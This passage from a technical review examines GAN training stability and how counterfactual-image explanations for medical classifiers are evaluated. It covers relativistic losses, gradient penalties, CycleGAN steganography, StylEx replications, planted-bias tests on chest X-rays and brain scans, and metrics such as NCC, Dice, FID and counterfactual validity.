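| R3GAN (relativistic loss, modern network) | 1,000 | 0.029 | 971 |

The first two rows differ only in the loss, so they are good evidence for the relativistic loss. The Wasserstein result comes from a wider comparison of systems in which the networks probably differed too, but it still weakens the claim that the Wasserstein loss removes mode collapse. The generator missed 41 combinations and covered the others so unevenly that its variety was about half what it should have been. Arjovsky and colleagues assumed a critic at its optimum when they argued that collapse is impossible, and a real critic may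 never reach that optimum.

Comparing images in pairs cannot by itself explain the advantage over the Wasserstein GAN. Without the logarithm and exponential, the formula would be the average of $D(y)-D(x)$. This equals the difference between the two average scores, which is the Wasserstein objective. The rest of the advantage must come from the curved loss, the penalty on the discriminator and the network.

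### Circling around the solution

Two networks that respond to each other may never settle. The one-number example shows this with very little algebra. The real data are always 0, the generator outputs $t$, and the critic is the line $h(x) = wx$. The critic maximises $h(0)-h(t) = -wt$ and the generator minimises it. If both take a gradient step of size $\eta$ at the same time,

$$t \to t + \eta w, \qquad w \to w - \eta t .$$

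The solution is $t = w = 0$, but each step multiplies $t^2 + w^2$ by $1+\eta^2$, so the pair moves away from it. With $\eta = 0.1$, the pair circles the solution about every 63 steps, and its distance from the solution doubles about every 139 steps. The generator's output repeatedly passes the correct value, overshooting by more each time.

The standard gradient penalty stops the growth, but the training still doesn't settle. The penalty pushes the critic's slope towards 1 or −1, while the generator stops moving only when the slope is 0. Even if the critic reaches its optimum before every generator update, each update still moves the generator by about the step size $\eta$. From $t = 0.03$ it goes to −0.07, then back to about 0.03, and it keeps alternating while the step size stays the same.

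A zero-centred penalty avoids this by pushing the slope towards 0. Huang and colleagues use two of them, written for a weight $\gamma$ as

$$R_1 = \frac{\gamma}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\|\nabla D(x)\|^2, \qquad R_2 = \frac{\gamma}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y}\|\nabla D(y)\|^2 .$$

$R_1$ applies to real images and $R_2$ to generated ones. Adding either to the example changes the critic's step to $w \to w - \eta(t + \gamma w)$. With $\gamma = 1$ and $\eta = 0.1$, the swings shrink by almost 5% per step. According to Huang and colleagues, Mescheder and colleagues proved in 2018 that zero-centred penalties make ordinary GANs converge when training starts close to the solution, and that the Wasserstein GAN's penalty does not. Huang and colleagues extended the proof to the relativistic loss.

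Real training starts far from the solution, where these proofs do not apply. On Stacked MNIST, training with $R_1$ alone diverged early under both the original and the relativistic loss, although the theory covers that case. For the relativistic loss, varying $\gamma$ from 0.1 to 100 did not help. The discriminator's gradients had exploded on generated images, which $R_1$ does not penalize. With both penalties, training was stable under either loss.

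The choice of optimiser also matters, because many optimisers use momentum, which adds part of the earlier updates to each new one. When the two networks circle instead of converging, those earlier updates were computed against a version of the other network that has since changed. Baumgartner et al., Singla et al. and Huang et al. all set momentum to zero.

A difference map may depend on when training stopped, which is a problem if the map is used as an explanation. Baumgartner and colleagues monitored VA-GAN on a separate validation set, which helps to detect gross failures. Comparing one patient's maps from several late stages of training would directly measure how much they change.

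Huang and colleagues' R3GAN combines the relativistic loss and both penalties with a modern network. Changing the loss alone improved the FID on faces only from 12.46 to 11.65. Redesigning the network, which they say the stable loss made possible, brought it to 7.05. They warn that R3GAN is not suited to direct use in image editing because it lacks features for encoding an existing image or changing one property at a time. *Beyond Data Scarcity Optimizing R3GAN for Medical Image Generation from Small Datasets* (2025) used it to generate embryo images from limited data, which is a different task from altering a given patient's image. The relativistic loss needs only scores for real and generated images, so it could in principle replace the Wasserstein loss in VA-GAN.

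### A critic that does not measure the distance

The main argument for the Wasserstein GAN was that its critic measures how far the generated images are from the real ones. Stanczuk and colleagues tested this on two fixed sets of 10,000 small colour photographs, using linear programming to compute the exact Wasserstein distance between them, which was 41.21. They then trained a critic with the usual gradient penalty for 300,000 updates. After they corrected for the critic's steepest slope, its estimate was about a tenth of the true distance. Changing the penalty weight, batch size, learning rate and network did not fix the error.

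This task was easier than real training, in which the generated images keep changing. VA-GAN's critic usually gets five updates before the generator changes again. Even with two-dimensional data in eight clusters, the true distance at the end of training was almost seven times the critic's estimate.

Stanczuk and colleagues found that a more accurate estimate of the Wasserstein distance made generated faces worse. A GAN trained with a method that closely approximated the distance between batches of real and generated images produced blurry faces, while one trained with the standard gradient penalty produced faces that looked realistic. Part of the reason is that small batches represent a distribution poorly. For simple random data with 20 dimensions, they estimated that reducing the error to 0.1 would take more than $10^{20}$ samples.

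The distance itself also favours blur because it compares images pixel by pixel. Two sharp faces in slightly different positions can be far apart by this measure, while a blurred average is moderately close to both. A generator that returned photographs from the dataset scored worse on batches than a set of blurred cluster centres.

Stanczuk and colleagues conclude that Wasserstein GANs work for a different reason, probably the limit on the critic's slope. They cite evidence that such limits also stabilise GANs with other losses, and a large comparison in which the original GAN did about as well once tuned. The Wasserstein loss addresses vanishing gradients, but the stability often credited to it seems to come mostly from the slope penalty and careful tuning.

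In VA-GAN, a weak critic also changes the size of the map, because the weight $\lambda$ balances the critic's score against the L1 penalty. With an ideal critic, removing a fixed pattern from $k$ pixels lowers the total loss only if $\lambda$ is at most $1/\sqrt{k}$. If the critic's score improves by only a tenth as much, the limit is also a tenth as high. Baumgartner and colleagues probably used a weight of 0.00004 for a summed norm on brain scans, which would still be below the lowered limit of 0.000066 for a pattern that covers the whole scan. With a larger weight, an undertrained critic could cause the map to omit real signs of disease.

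### What the return trip can hide

Murtaza warns that an under-constrained mapping between classes can produce irrelevant changes, and uses cycle consistency to constrain it further. But the cycle loss also rewards a generator for leaving hidden traces of what it removed.

Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, found hidden information in the street maps produced by a CycleGAN they had trained to turn aerial photographs into maps and back. The reconstructed photographs showed details of a roof that was plain grey in the map. The first generator had encoded those details in the map as a faint, fine-grained pattern, and the second had learned to decode it.

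An X-ray has enough pixels to store a lesion in a pattern too faint to notice. An image of 256 by 256 pixels has 65,536 of them, and shifting a pixel up or down by one grey level can encode one bit. A lesion of 30 by 30 pixels with 256 grey levels takes 7,200 bits, so the pattern could store it nine times over. The discriminator may detect some such patterns, but it has to learn to.

If the generator also darkens the lesion by 40 grey levels, the visible change adds up to 36,000 grey levels over the image and the hidden pattern to 65,536, or 65% of the total difference. The pattern would hardly show in a difference map, because the change to the lesion is 40 times as strong at each pixel. But researchers often rescale each map to its own maximum, as Singla and colleagues did when they compared theirs with saliency maps. If the largest visible change in another patient is only two levels,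 the pattern will appear at half the maximum strength all over the rescaled map, and a reader could mistake it for widespread disease.

The hidden pattern can also affect the classifier, because it consists of many tiny pixel changes like those that adversarial noise uses to change a classifier's prediction. The new prediction may then come partly from the pattern, while the user attributes it to the visible change. Rounding the altered image to whole grey levels, or adding a little random noise, should disrupt the faintest patterns. If the classifier then returns to its old prediction, or the return generator can no longer restore the lesion, the altered image contained more than a person could see.

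VA-GAN has no return generator, so its training doesn't encourage hiding information in the output. An L1 penalty on the map, as in Zhao's method, discourages hiding even when there is a cycle loss, since in this example the penalty for the hidden pattern is almost twice that for the visible change. CycleGAN has no such penalty, although its outputs sometimes barely differ from the input. Generators of either type can also visibly add or erase lesions that they should have left unchanged.

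### Two attempts to rebuild StylEx

Published results often come from successful training runs, so a replication can show how much that success depended on unreported details. Two groups tried to reproduce StylEx.

van de Geijn, Kyriacou and colleagues (2022), in *[Re] Explaining in Style*, started from a notebook that contained the AttFind search procedure and a single trained model for judging age from faces. The original researchers could not release the training code because it depended on internal software. Their paper also omitted the number of training steps, many other settings and the source of the face labels. The replicators worked out the architecture from the released weights, with some help from one of the original researchers. They then rebuilt it in PyTorch, a different software framework, and copied the weights across. This was difficult because the two frameworks pad the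 edges of images differently.

With the original weights, AttFind found the same four leading features for age, including glasses and white hair, so the claim about the search held. One number did not match the paper, which gives a probability of 17% for a face where both the rebuilt classifier and the one in the notebook gave 39%. In a user study, 30 people told the features apart about as well as the original participants had, although some of the material came from the original researchers.

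Training was much less successful. The original training had taken about a week on eight graphics cards, so van de Geijn and colleagues trained on 32-by-32-pixel images of handwritten 8s and 9s, which took nine hours. They also replaced StylEx's logistic loss with a Wasserstein loss with a gradient penalty. They called the training "volatile". The reconstruction error would stay at one level for a long time and then drop suddenly, and in some runs it did not drop within 50,000 steps. They tried two training schemes because they did not know which one had produced the original results, and only one converged. The Wasserstein loss evidently did not guarantee stable training, but the failures cannot be attributed to it because so many other things had changed.

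In the run that converged, the classifier labelled every image an 8, so the generator had in effect trained without a classifier. If a classifier gives every image the same output, StylEx's KL term is zero whatever the generator produces, so it cannot be used to detect the mistake. Van de Geijn and colleagues therefore could not test the central claim that including the classifier in training makes the generator learn the features the classifier uses.

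In a separate paper with the same title, *[Re] Explaining in Style*, van der Vleuten, Radusinović and colleagues (2022) also rewrote the training code and trained new models on three datasets at reduced resolution. Their study with 54 people supported the claims that users can identify the features "to a certain degree", that the features are distinct and that changing them is sufficient to change the classifier's prediction. But van der Vleuten and colleagues add that the lower resolution and poorer images prevent a direct comparison with the original results. They also found that the FID rose with the number of features changed, as one would expect, since StylEx never applies its discriminator to the edited images.

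The StylEx runs show that repeated training can succeed or fail, but not how much the explanations vary between successful runs, because van de Geijn and colleagues ran out of time before they could apply AttFind to their own trained model. To measure that variation, one would train several generators for the same classifier on the same images, change only the random initial weights, and compare the maps for each patient. Since a map that mixes up the patients can score as well on VA-GAN's objective as one that removes the disease, two runs could both reach the lowest possible loss and still produce different explanations for the same patient.

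## Experiments with a known answer: planted effects, planted biases and repeat scans

When two training runs produce different maps for the same patient, researchers usually cannot tell which is right because, as Munroe and colleagues note, they seldom have a correct explanation to compare with. Some therefore create cases with a known answer by drawing an effect into artificial images or adding a misleading mark to real ones. For a few diseases, they can also compare scans of the same person taken before and after diagnosis.

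### Squares in noise

Baumgartner and colleagues tested VA-GAN on 10,000 artificial images of 112 by 112 pixels. Half were "healthy" and contained only blurred random noise. The "patient" images also had a square in the centre and a second at the lower right or upper left. Both kinds of patient had the same label, and the position of the second square varied by up to five pixels.

They compared each method's map $a$ with the true map $b$ of the squares by normalised cross-correlation (NCC),

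$$\mathrm{NCC}(a,b) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{p}\frac{(a_p-\bar a)(b_p-\bar b)}{\sigma_a\,\sigma_b} ,$$

where $p$ runs over the $N$ pixels, $\bar a$ and $\bar b$ are the averages of the two maps, and $\sigma_a$ and $\sigma_b$ are their standard deviations. The score is 1 if the maps have the same pattern, however strong or faint, and about 0 if they are unrelated. The table shows the average scores, together with those from a second experiment on brain scans.

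| Method | Artificial images | Repeat brain scans |
|---|---|---|
| VA-GAN | 0.94 | 0.27 |
| Class activation mapping | 0.48 | 0.09 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| Additive perturbation | 0.06 | 0.11 |

Integrated gradients averages the classifier's gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. Guided backpropagation keeps only the positive gradients at each layer. Additive perturbation is the classifier-based search that Baumgartner and colleagues built for comparison.

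VA-GAN recovered the class effect almost completely. It doesn't use a classifier, so its score is not evidence about one. The low scores of the other methods are harder to interpret, because a correct explanation of a classifier could also score badly. Every patient image has the central square, so a classifier can ignore the second one. If the squares are 20 pixels wide, a perfect map of the central square alone scores about 0.70. If the classifier uses only that square's outline, one pixel wide, a perfect explanation scores about 0.30. Integrated gradients scored 0.36 and marked mostly the edges of the central square. Its map could be a poor explanation of its classifier or a good explanation of a classifier that uses very few pixels.

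Class activation mapping usually found both squares, but Baumgartner and colleagues had applied it to a different network, with two pooling layers removed to get sharper maps. Each point in that network's last layer therefore depended on an area of only 39 by 39 pixels. This area was often too small to include both squares, which the researchers suggest may have helped the method separate them.

The artificial images also suit VA-GAN unusually well. The disease is a pattern added to noise, so an additive map can remove it. The noise is unrelated to the disease, whereas real patients and healthy people may also differ in age or in how they were scanned.

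### Scans before and after the diagnosis

To test VA-GAN on real disease, Baumgartner and colleagues found 50 people in their test set who had progressed from mild cognitive impairment to Alzheimer's disease between two scans. They aligned each person's two scans without changing the shape of the brain and subtracted one from the other to obtain the observed change. VA-GAN received only the later scan. Its maps had an average correlation of 0.27 with the observed change, compared with 0.13 for integrated gradients, the best of the saliency methods. The standard deviation between patients was 0.15, so the standard error of VA-GAN's average is about 0.02, and the gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

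VA-GAN's maps showed shrinkage in the hippocampus and around the ventricles and, in a patient with more advanced disease, in the temporal lobe. The gradient-based maps and the additive perturbations tended to mark only the hippocampus, the region that best predicts Alzheimer's. Baumgartner and colleagues took this to mean that the classifiers had ignored the other regions, as they had ignored the second square. That is plausible, but here nobody knew which regions the classifiers used.

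The observed change is a noisy standard because two scans taken at different times differ in brightness and are never perfectly aligned. If the disease accounts for a share $v$ of the variation in the observed change and the rest is unrelated noise, even a perfect map of the disease scores only $\sqrt{v}$, which is 0.32 when $v = 0.1$. A score of 0.27 could therefore be nearly perfect or quite poor, depending on $v$, which nobody has measured.

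Ageing can make the score too high. The patients aged between the scans, so the observed change includes ageing. A map that also captures ageing, as VA-GAN's does, would match that change better than a map of the disease alone. Baumgartner and colleagues wrote that it was hard to draw conclusions from these scores.

Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues repeated the test with more people. Their deformation method, DeFI-GAN, reached an average NCC of 0.365 on 259 pairs of brain scans from 143 people, and 0.204 on 547 pairs of chest X-rays from 354 people who had developed the lung disease COPD between the two images. It outperformed VA-GAN on both datasets.

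The 0.365 is not directly comparable with Baumgartner's 0.27, because Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues prepared the scans somewhat differently and chose the best stage of training by its NCC on a validation set of repeat scans. They also obtained a higher score for VA-GAN than Baumgartner and colleagues had, and thought this was probably because of how they chose the stage. Choosing it this way requires repeat scans during development, which are not available for many diseases. For the X-rays, they aligned each pair with a method that can also stretch the image. Since COPD enlarges the lungs, the alignment may have removed some of the real change.

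Both DeFI-GAN scores are averages over five models trained from different random starting points. The standard deviations were only 0.014 and 0.006, so the average quality of the maps hardly depended on the starting point. The maps for a single patient could still vary a lot between models, because two maps that each have a correlation of 0.365 with the same observed change can have a correlation with each other anywhere from −0.73 to 1.

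### Circles, tuberculosis and brain tumours

Zia and colleagues tested CX-GAN, their cycle-consistent alternative to VA-GAN, on artificial images and on two medical datasets where experts had outlined the disease. On the artificial images, VA-GAN roughly reproduced its earlier success, with an NCC of 0.92, against 0.95 for the integrated version of CX-GAN. The test does not repeat Baumgartner's demonstration that a classifier can ignore the second sign, because the artificial patients had a circle at either the top left or the bottom right and no feature common to all of them, so an accurate classifier had to detect both kinds of patient.

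To compare a map with an outline, they turned the map into a mask. Intersection over union (IoU) is the area shared by the mask and the outline divided by the total area they cover together. The Dice score is twice the shared area divided by the sum of the mask's and the outline's areas. Both scores are 100% for a perfect match.

| Method | Artificial images, IoU / Dice | Tuberculosis, IoU / Dice | Brain tumours, IoU / Dice |
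|---|---|---|---|
| Class activation mapping | 10.4 / 18.8 | 19.67 / 28.56 | 30.8 / 45.1 |
| Grad-CAM | 30.7 / 47 | 32.33 / 45.19 | 54.7 / 60.3 |
| VA-GAN | 87.2 / 92.8 | 29.15 / 53.91 | 89.5 / 93.2 |
| CX-GAN, two-stage | 90.1 / 93.6 | 61.4 / 73.3 | 77.1 / 81.2 |
| CX-GAN, integrated | 91.4 / 95.5 | 74.73 / 81.47 | 91.4 / 94 |

(Grad-CAM is a version of class activation mapping that uses gradients to weight the feature maps.)

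VA-GAN's two scores for tuberculosis are inconsistent if both are averages over the same images. For a single image with an IoU of $I$, written as a fraction, the Dice score is exactly $2I/(1+I)$. This curve bends downwards, so the average Dice score can't exceed the value of the formula at the average IoU. VA-GAN's IoU of 29.15% limits its Dice score to 45.1%, but the table lists 53.91%. CXplain, another method in the paper, also exceeds the limit on the artificial images, with an IoU of 12.32% and a Dice score of 27.88%. There may be a misprint, or the two columns may use different averages. If VA-GAN's Dice score is correct, its IoU must be at least 36.9%, which is still about half of CX-GAN's.

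Zia and colleagues write that they used the highest value in each map as the threshold for its mask. Taken literally, this would leave a single pixel in most masks and an IoU near zero. The real threshold, which affects every score in the table, must have been lower.

They attribute VA-GAN's errors to its freedom to turn a patient's image into any normal-looking one, which cycle consistency is meant to restrict. The tuberculosis scores fit this explanation. The brain tumour scores fit it less well, because the two-stage version of CX-GAN also uses cycle consistency but did worse than VA-GAN.

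Zia and colleagues also report a measure called non-resemblance, which is meant to show how much each region changed. For the brain tumours, VA-GAN scored 0.44 inside the tumour and 0.68 outside it, while CX-GAN scored 0.67 and 0.33. These scores are weak evidence for two reasons. If VA-GAN changed healthy tissue more than the tumour, it is hard to see how its masks matched the tumours with an IoU of 89.5%. The printed formula is also 1 minus the average difference between the two images, so an unchanged region scores 1, the opposite of what the name suggests.

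Murtaza, who co-wrote the 2023 paper, published a second paper on CX-GAN in 2026. Its scores match the 2023 scores to the last decimal place for every method it lists, but it describes a map that works in the opposite direction and a smaller collection of tuberculosis X-rays. The two papers should count as one experiment, and it is unclear which design produced the scores.

Sun and colleagues (2024) used expert outlines to evaluate Attri-Net, a classifier that bases its answer on a counterfactual map. They measured disease sensitivity, the share of a map's total attribution that falls inside the outline, and found that training the model to keep its maps within expert regions raised this share considerably.

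| Method | CheXpert | ChestX-ray8 | VinDr-CXR |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.219 | 0.278 | 0.067 |
| Attri-Net | 0.207 | 0.158 | 0.075 |
| Attri-Net with approximate regions | 0.400 | 0.327 | 0.156 |
| Attri-Net with exact regions | – | – | 0.204 |

(SHAP estimates the contribution of each part of an image by hiding parts in many combinations. The columns are collections of chest X-rays.)

This improvement was largely to be expected, because the guidance loss rewards almost exactly what disease sensitivity measures. Since the test X-rays were new, the improvement shows that the model had learned where such diseases usually appear. Using approximate regions lowered its accuracy slightly. On CheXpert, the area under the ROC curve (AUC), where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, fell from 0.873 to 0.848. Sun and colleagues suggest that the unguided model may have used features unrelated to the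 disease. If so, its lower disease sensitivity partly reflected how it actually worked.

### A classifier that confuses smiling with gender

Outlines and repeat scans show where a disease is, but to test whether an explanation reflects a classifier, researchers need to know what the classifier uses. They can influence that by changing its training data. Singla and colleagues did this to test Progressive Exaggeration, their conditional GAN that generates an image for a requested classifier score. They trained one classifier to recognise smiles using photographs in which every smiling person was a man, and a second using photographs balanced by gender.

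They then generated faces with more or less of a smile for each classifier and used a separate program to classify each face by gender.

| Classifier | Requested face | Judged male | Gender differs from the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased | Smiling | 52% | 12% |
| Biased | Not smiling | 18% | 35% |
| Balanced | Smiling | 48% | 7% |
| Balanced | Not smiling | 47% | 8% |

If the biased classifier treats male features as a sign of smiling, removing a smile should make faces look more female, and adding one should make them look more male. The table shows a clear shift when smiles are removed but only a small one when they are added, so a user who looked only at added smiles could easily miss the bias.

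The generator may have contributed to the difference. If Singla and colleagues trained the generator for the biased classifier on the biased photographs, it would have learned to associate smiling with male faces whether or not the classifier relied on gender. Training both generators on the same balanced photographs would rule this out. Any difference between their images would then come from the classifiers or from chance variation between training runs.

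### Several explanations for one image

A classifier may use several features, while Progressive Exaggeration produces only one series of images for each input. Ghandeharioun, Li and colleagues (2021), in *DISSECT*, extended it to produce $K$ series, each meant to change a different feature. The generator receives the requested score and the number $k$ of the series. A further network $R$, the disentangler, looks at two images and guesses which series produced the change. Its loss, which the generator also tries to lower, is

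$$\mathcal{L}_r = \mathrm{CE}\big(k,\,R(x,\bar x_k)\big) + \mathrm{CE}\big(k,\,R(\bar x_k,\tilde x_k)\big) .$$

Here $\bar x_k$ is the altered image, $\tilde x_k$ is the result of returning it to the original score, and CE is the cross-entropy, which is low when $R$ gives the correct series a high probability. If two series make the same change, $R$ cannot distinguish them, so the generator can lower the loss by making their changes different.

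Ghandeharioun and colleagues first used computer-drawn scenes of coloured objects. They trained a classifier to output yes if the object was red or the floor was cyan, so either change could turn a no into a yes. Progressive Exaggeration found only one of these changes. A modified version with two series but no disentangler found the same one twice, and DISSECT found both. All three methods changed the classifier's output as requested for at least 98% of images, so this success rate didn't show that two of them had missed half of the classifier's rule.

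The second dataset, SynthDerm, has more than 2,600 drawings of skin lesions. A lesion is labelled "melanoma" if it is asymmetrical, has a jagged border or more than one colour, or does not fit in a 40-by-40-pixel square. Surgical markings are not part of this rule, but they are more common in the melanoma images. DISSECT's series included uneven colours, jagged borders, asymmetrical shapes and surgical markings. A separately trained network identified the correct series for 74.6% of DISSECT's images, compared with 0.7% for the version without a disentangler.

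Ghandeharioun and colleagues concluded that the markings influenced the classifier's decisions. The planted correlation makes this likely but doesn't guarantee it, because the lesion alone determines the label and a classifier could learn to ignore the markings. Drawing markings on benign lesions and changing nothing else would test this directly.

The third test used photographs of faces, with the training images chosen so that every smiling person had blond hair or a fringe, while the others had dark hair and no fringe. DISSECT's first series mainly made the hair blond, and the second was an attempt to add a fringe. The version without a disentangler again produced two series with the same change.

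DISSECT produced two series of images in this test, which had two planted biases, but someone examining an unfamiliar classifier would not know how many series to ask for. The disentangler's loss also does not require the differences between series to be visible. A generator could satisfy it by adding a different faint pattern to the images of each series, much as CycleGAN can hide information in a translated image and use it to reconstruct the original. The published images show visible differences, so the generator evidently did more than this. Ghandeharioun and colleagues warn that DISSECT may miss biases and that some of its series may have no clear meaning.

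### Tags, lines and dots on chest X-rays

In *Right for the Wrong Reason*, Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023) compared six explanation methods on chest X-rays with planted biases. The classifiers had to recognise an enlarged heart. In the training data, 0, 20, 50, 80 or 100% of the positive X-rays had an added mark, and the negative X-rays had none. The mark was a hospital tag, a set of bright vertical lines or a slanted obstruction at the bottom. The test data contained the same share of marks, so relying on them improved the classifiers' results. When all the positive X-rays were marked, the classifiers' AUC was almost perfect.

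The first measure, confounder sensitivity, is the share of the mark's pixels that are among the 10% of pixels with the strongest attribution. The second is the NCC between the explanations of an X-ray with and without the mark, which should be low if the mark changes the classifier's prediction. Sun and colleagues applied both measures only to X-rays whose predicted class changed when they added the mark, so they knew that the mark affected the classifier.

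Attri-Net and SHAP performed best. SHAP was very good at finding the tag but had trouble with the bright lines, probably because it scores whole regions and a small tag fits inside one. Only Attri-Net marked the lines in a way people could easily understand. Guided backpropagation scored about the same whether or not the training data contained marks, which agrees with earlier tests, cited by Munroe and colleagues, in which its maps did not depend on the network's upper layers.

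A random map would score about 0.1 on the first measure, confounder sensitivity, because a tenth of all pixels fall in the top tenth. Sun and colleagues take 0 as the ideal when the training data has no marks, but they keep only X-rays where the mark changed the prediction, so even then an explanation that points to the mark may be correct. Some results for the 100% condition are missing because no X-ray passed this selection. This is surprising, since a classifier that depended entirely on the mark should change its prediction most often.

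The comparison also involves two classifiers, because Attri-Net explained its own decisions while the other five methods explained a standard network called ResNet50. SHAP tended to mark only the planted feature, whereas Attri-Net also marked signs of an enlarged heart, and Sun and colleagues suggest that the two classifiers may have worked differently. Gifsplanation was the only method tested that produced counterfactual images for an existing classifier, and it uses an autoencoder rather than a GAN. The results therefore provide little evidence about GANs of the Progressive Exaggeration type.

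Sun and colleagues scored only X-rays where the classifier used the tag. A generator trained on the same data would tend to remove the tag whether or not the classifier used it, just as it would tend to remove a chest drain. To test for false alarms, one would need to explain a classifier that had learned to ignore the tag, using a generator whose training data still contained it, and check that the explanation left the tag in place.

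*Debiasing Counterfactuals In the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2023) describes data that could support such a test. It adds a black dot with a radius of nine pixels to the centre of 90% of the X-rays with pneumonia and to a few of the healthy ones. A classifier that uses signs of the disease and one that uses the dot will disagree about healthy X-rays with a dot and pneumonia X-rays without one. Researchers can therefore use these two small groups to check which classifier an explanation fits.

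Sun and colleagues (2024) printed the text "CXR-ROOM1" on X-rays showing an enlarged heart. The text was visible in Attri-Net's global explanation (its average maps and weights) and was less prominent after training with expert regions. Such a bias could be easier to notice in the average map than in single cases.

In all these tests the researchers knew what they had planted, and most of their measures used its exact position, which a developer looking for an unknown bias wouldn't have. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) casts doubt on whether explanations would reveal a shortcut to that developer. According to Sun and colleagues, its experiments covered four gradient-based methods on X-rays of hands and knees. Earlier work by the 2022 paper's team had found that many methods could detect a misleading background in photographs of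 birds and dogs. The later result doesn't apply directly to counterfactual images, which could make an unexpected change easier to recognise, but the developer still wouldn't know what to look for.

### Tumours that the network added or removed

Cohen, Luck and Honari (2018), in *Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation*, showed that a generator meant to change only the type of image can also change the diagnosis. They trained translation networks on two collections that differed in how common tumours were. The networks added tumours to some images and removed them from others. The correct answer was simple because the translation should have left every patient's diagnosis unchanged.

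As with the chest drains, the adversarial loss rewards the generator for making tumours as common as they are in the target collection. Making tumours equally common in both collections removes this reward, but the generator could still move them from one patient to another. Balancing a feature also requires labels for it, and Cohen and colleagues warn that unknown features may change too. They recommend that doctors not interpret translated images directly.

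Counterfactual explanations deliberately use the same mechanism to remove the signs of a class. This mechanism may also have helped reveal the planted bias in Singla and colleagues' experiment on smiles.

*Data synthesis and adversarial networks* (2021), a review of GANs in cancer imaging, discusses the experiment and possible remedies. The cycle loss did not prevent the errors, because here too CycleGAN had learned to hide features of the source image in its output. Pix2pix, a network that learns from matched pairs of images, was more stable but probably still invented some features. Matched pairs are possible when a patient has had two types of scan, but they are rarely available for counterfactual methods.

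The review also suggests a local reconstruction loss, which penalises errors in areas that an expert has marked. In an explanation of a tumour classifier, it could protect a pacemaker or a healthy organ while still letting the generator change the tumour. The loss would have to compare the original image with the counterfactual itself, unlike Singla and colleagues' reconstruction loss for X-rays. Even then, it would protect only the features that the expert had marked.

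## Measurements of the classifier's response to generated images

Researchers know the correct answer when they plant marks in the images, but not when they study a classifier already in use in a hospital. In either case, they can run the classifier on the altered images and record its scores. Most papers on counterfactual images report these scores, along with measurements of how realistic the images look and how much of the original they keep.

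### Validity, realism, identity and deletion

Counterfactual validity is the share of altered images that change the classifier's output by more than a set margin. Singla and colleagues count an altered image $x_c$ as a success when $|f(x)-f(x_c)| > 0.8$, where $x$ is the original image and $f$ is the classifier.

| X-ray | Original score | Score after alteration | Change | Passes the 0.8 margin | Crosses 0.5 |
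|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.90 | yes | yes |
| B | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.60 | no | yes |
| C | 0.10 | 0.97 | 0.87 | yes | yes |
| D | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.35 | no | no |
| E | 0.85 | 0.02 | 0.83 | yes | yes |

Three of the five X-rays pass, so the validity is 0.6. Counting every X-ray whose score crosses 0.5 would add B and raise the validity to 0.8. Some papers use one rule and some use the other, so validities from different papers may not be comparable.

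The margin also limits which images can be used, because a score between 0.2 and 0.8 cannot change by more than 0.8 in either direction. Singla and colleagues therefore used only X-rays that scored below 0.2, requesting a score of 1, and X-rays that scored above 0.8, requesting a score of 0. The result does not cover borderline cases, where a doctor may most want an explanation.

Realism is usually measured by the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). A separate network turns each image into a list of features, and each set of images then has a mean $\mu$ and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of those features. The distance between two sets is

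$$\mathrm{FID} = \|\mu_1-\mu_2\|_2^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\big).$$

This is the squared Wasserstein-2 distance between two normal distributions with those means and covariances. Wasserstein-2 is similar to $W_1$ but weights mass by the square of the distance it moves. For a single feature, the squared distance reduces to $(\mu_1-\mu_2)^2+(\sigma_1-\sigma_2)^2$.

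The FID depends heavily on which real images serve as the comparison. Suppose a feature averages 0 in clear X-rays and 2 in X-rays with fluid, with the same spread in both. A generator that returned every clear X-ray unchanged would have an FID of 0 against the originals, and one that produced perfect X-rays with fluid would have an FID of 4. The two values swap if the comparison uses real X-rays with fluid instead. *Local Label-Informed Feature Transfer for Generating Ground-Truth Medical Images* (2026) therefore reports each FID next to two reference values, one between two batches of the same class and one between healthy and diseased batches.

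Identity preservation is the degree to which the altered image still shows the same patient. To measure it, Singla and colleagues took X-rays in which an object detector had found a medical device, such as a pacemaker, and counted how often it found the same kind of device in the altered version with a probability above 0.5.

The deletion test evaluates attribution images. It removes pixels in order, starting with those the attribution image ranks highest, fills the gaps from their surroundings and records the classifier's score as more pixels are removed. A smaller area under the resulting curve is better. If the score starts at 0.9 and drops to 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 as each further quarter of the pixels is removed, the area is 0.25. If the attribution image ranks the pixels poorly, the score might instead drop from 0.9 to 0.8, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the area would be 0.55.

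### Chest X-rays: the most realistic images were the least valid

Singla and colleagues compared their conditional GAN, whose training includes a term for the classifier's score, with CycleGAN and xGEM. xGEM uses a variational autoencoder (VAE), a network that compresses images into short codes and decodes them. It searches for a code that decodes to an image that changes the classifier's prediction. The table gives each FID as a multiple of CycleGAN's.

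| Measure | Method | Enlarged heart | Pleural effusion | Oedema |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validity | Conditional GAN | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| | xGEM | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.66 |
| | CycleGAN | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.57 |
| FID, originals scoring below 0.2 | Conditional GAN | 4.3 | 3.7 | 1.9 |
| | xGEM | 12.5 | 9.2 | 5.0 |
| | CycleGAN | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| FID, originals scoring above 0.8 | Conditional GAN | 2.4 | 3.4 | 1.3 |
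| | xGEM | 5.6 | 10.1 | 3.5 |
| | CycleGAN | 1 | 1 | 1 |

CycleGAN had both a low FID and low validity because some of its outputs were almost identical to the X-rays they started from. Such images look real, but the classifier labels them the same way as the originals. Singla and colleagues computed the FID between the original X-rays and their altered versions, so changing little directly lowered the score. A generator that changes nothing would have had a higher FID if its outputs had been compared with real X-rays from the opposite group.

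Similarly, in *Looking in the mirror*, REVISE, which searches a VAE's latent codes, had the best FID on handwritten digits (1.96), but the classifier gave the requested answer for only 2% of its images.

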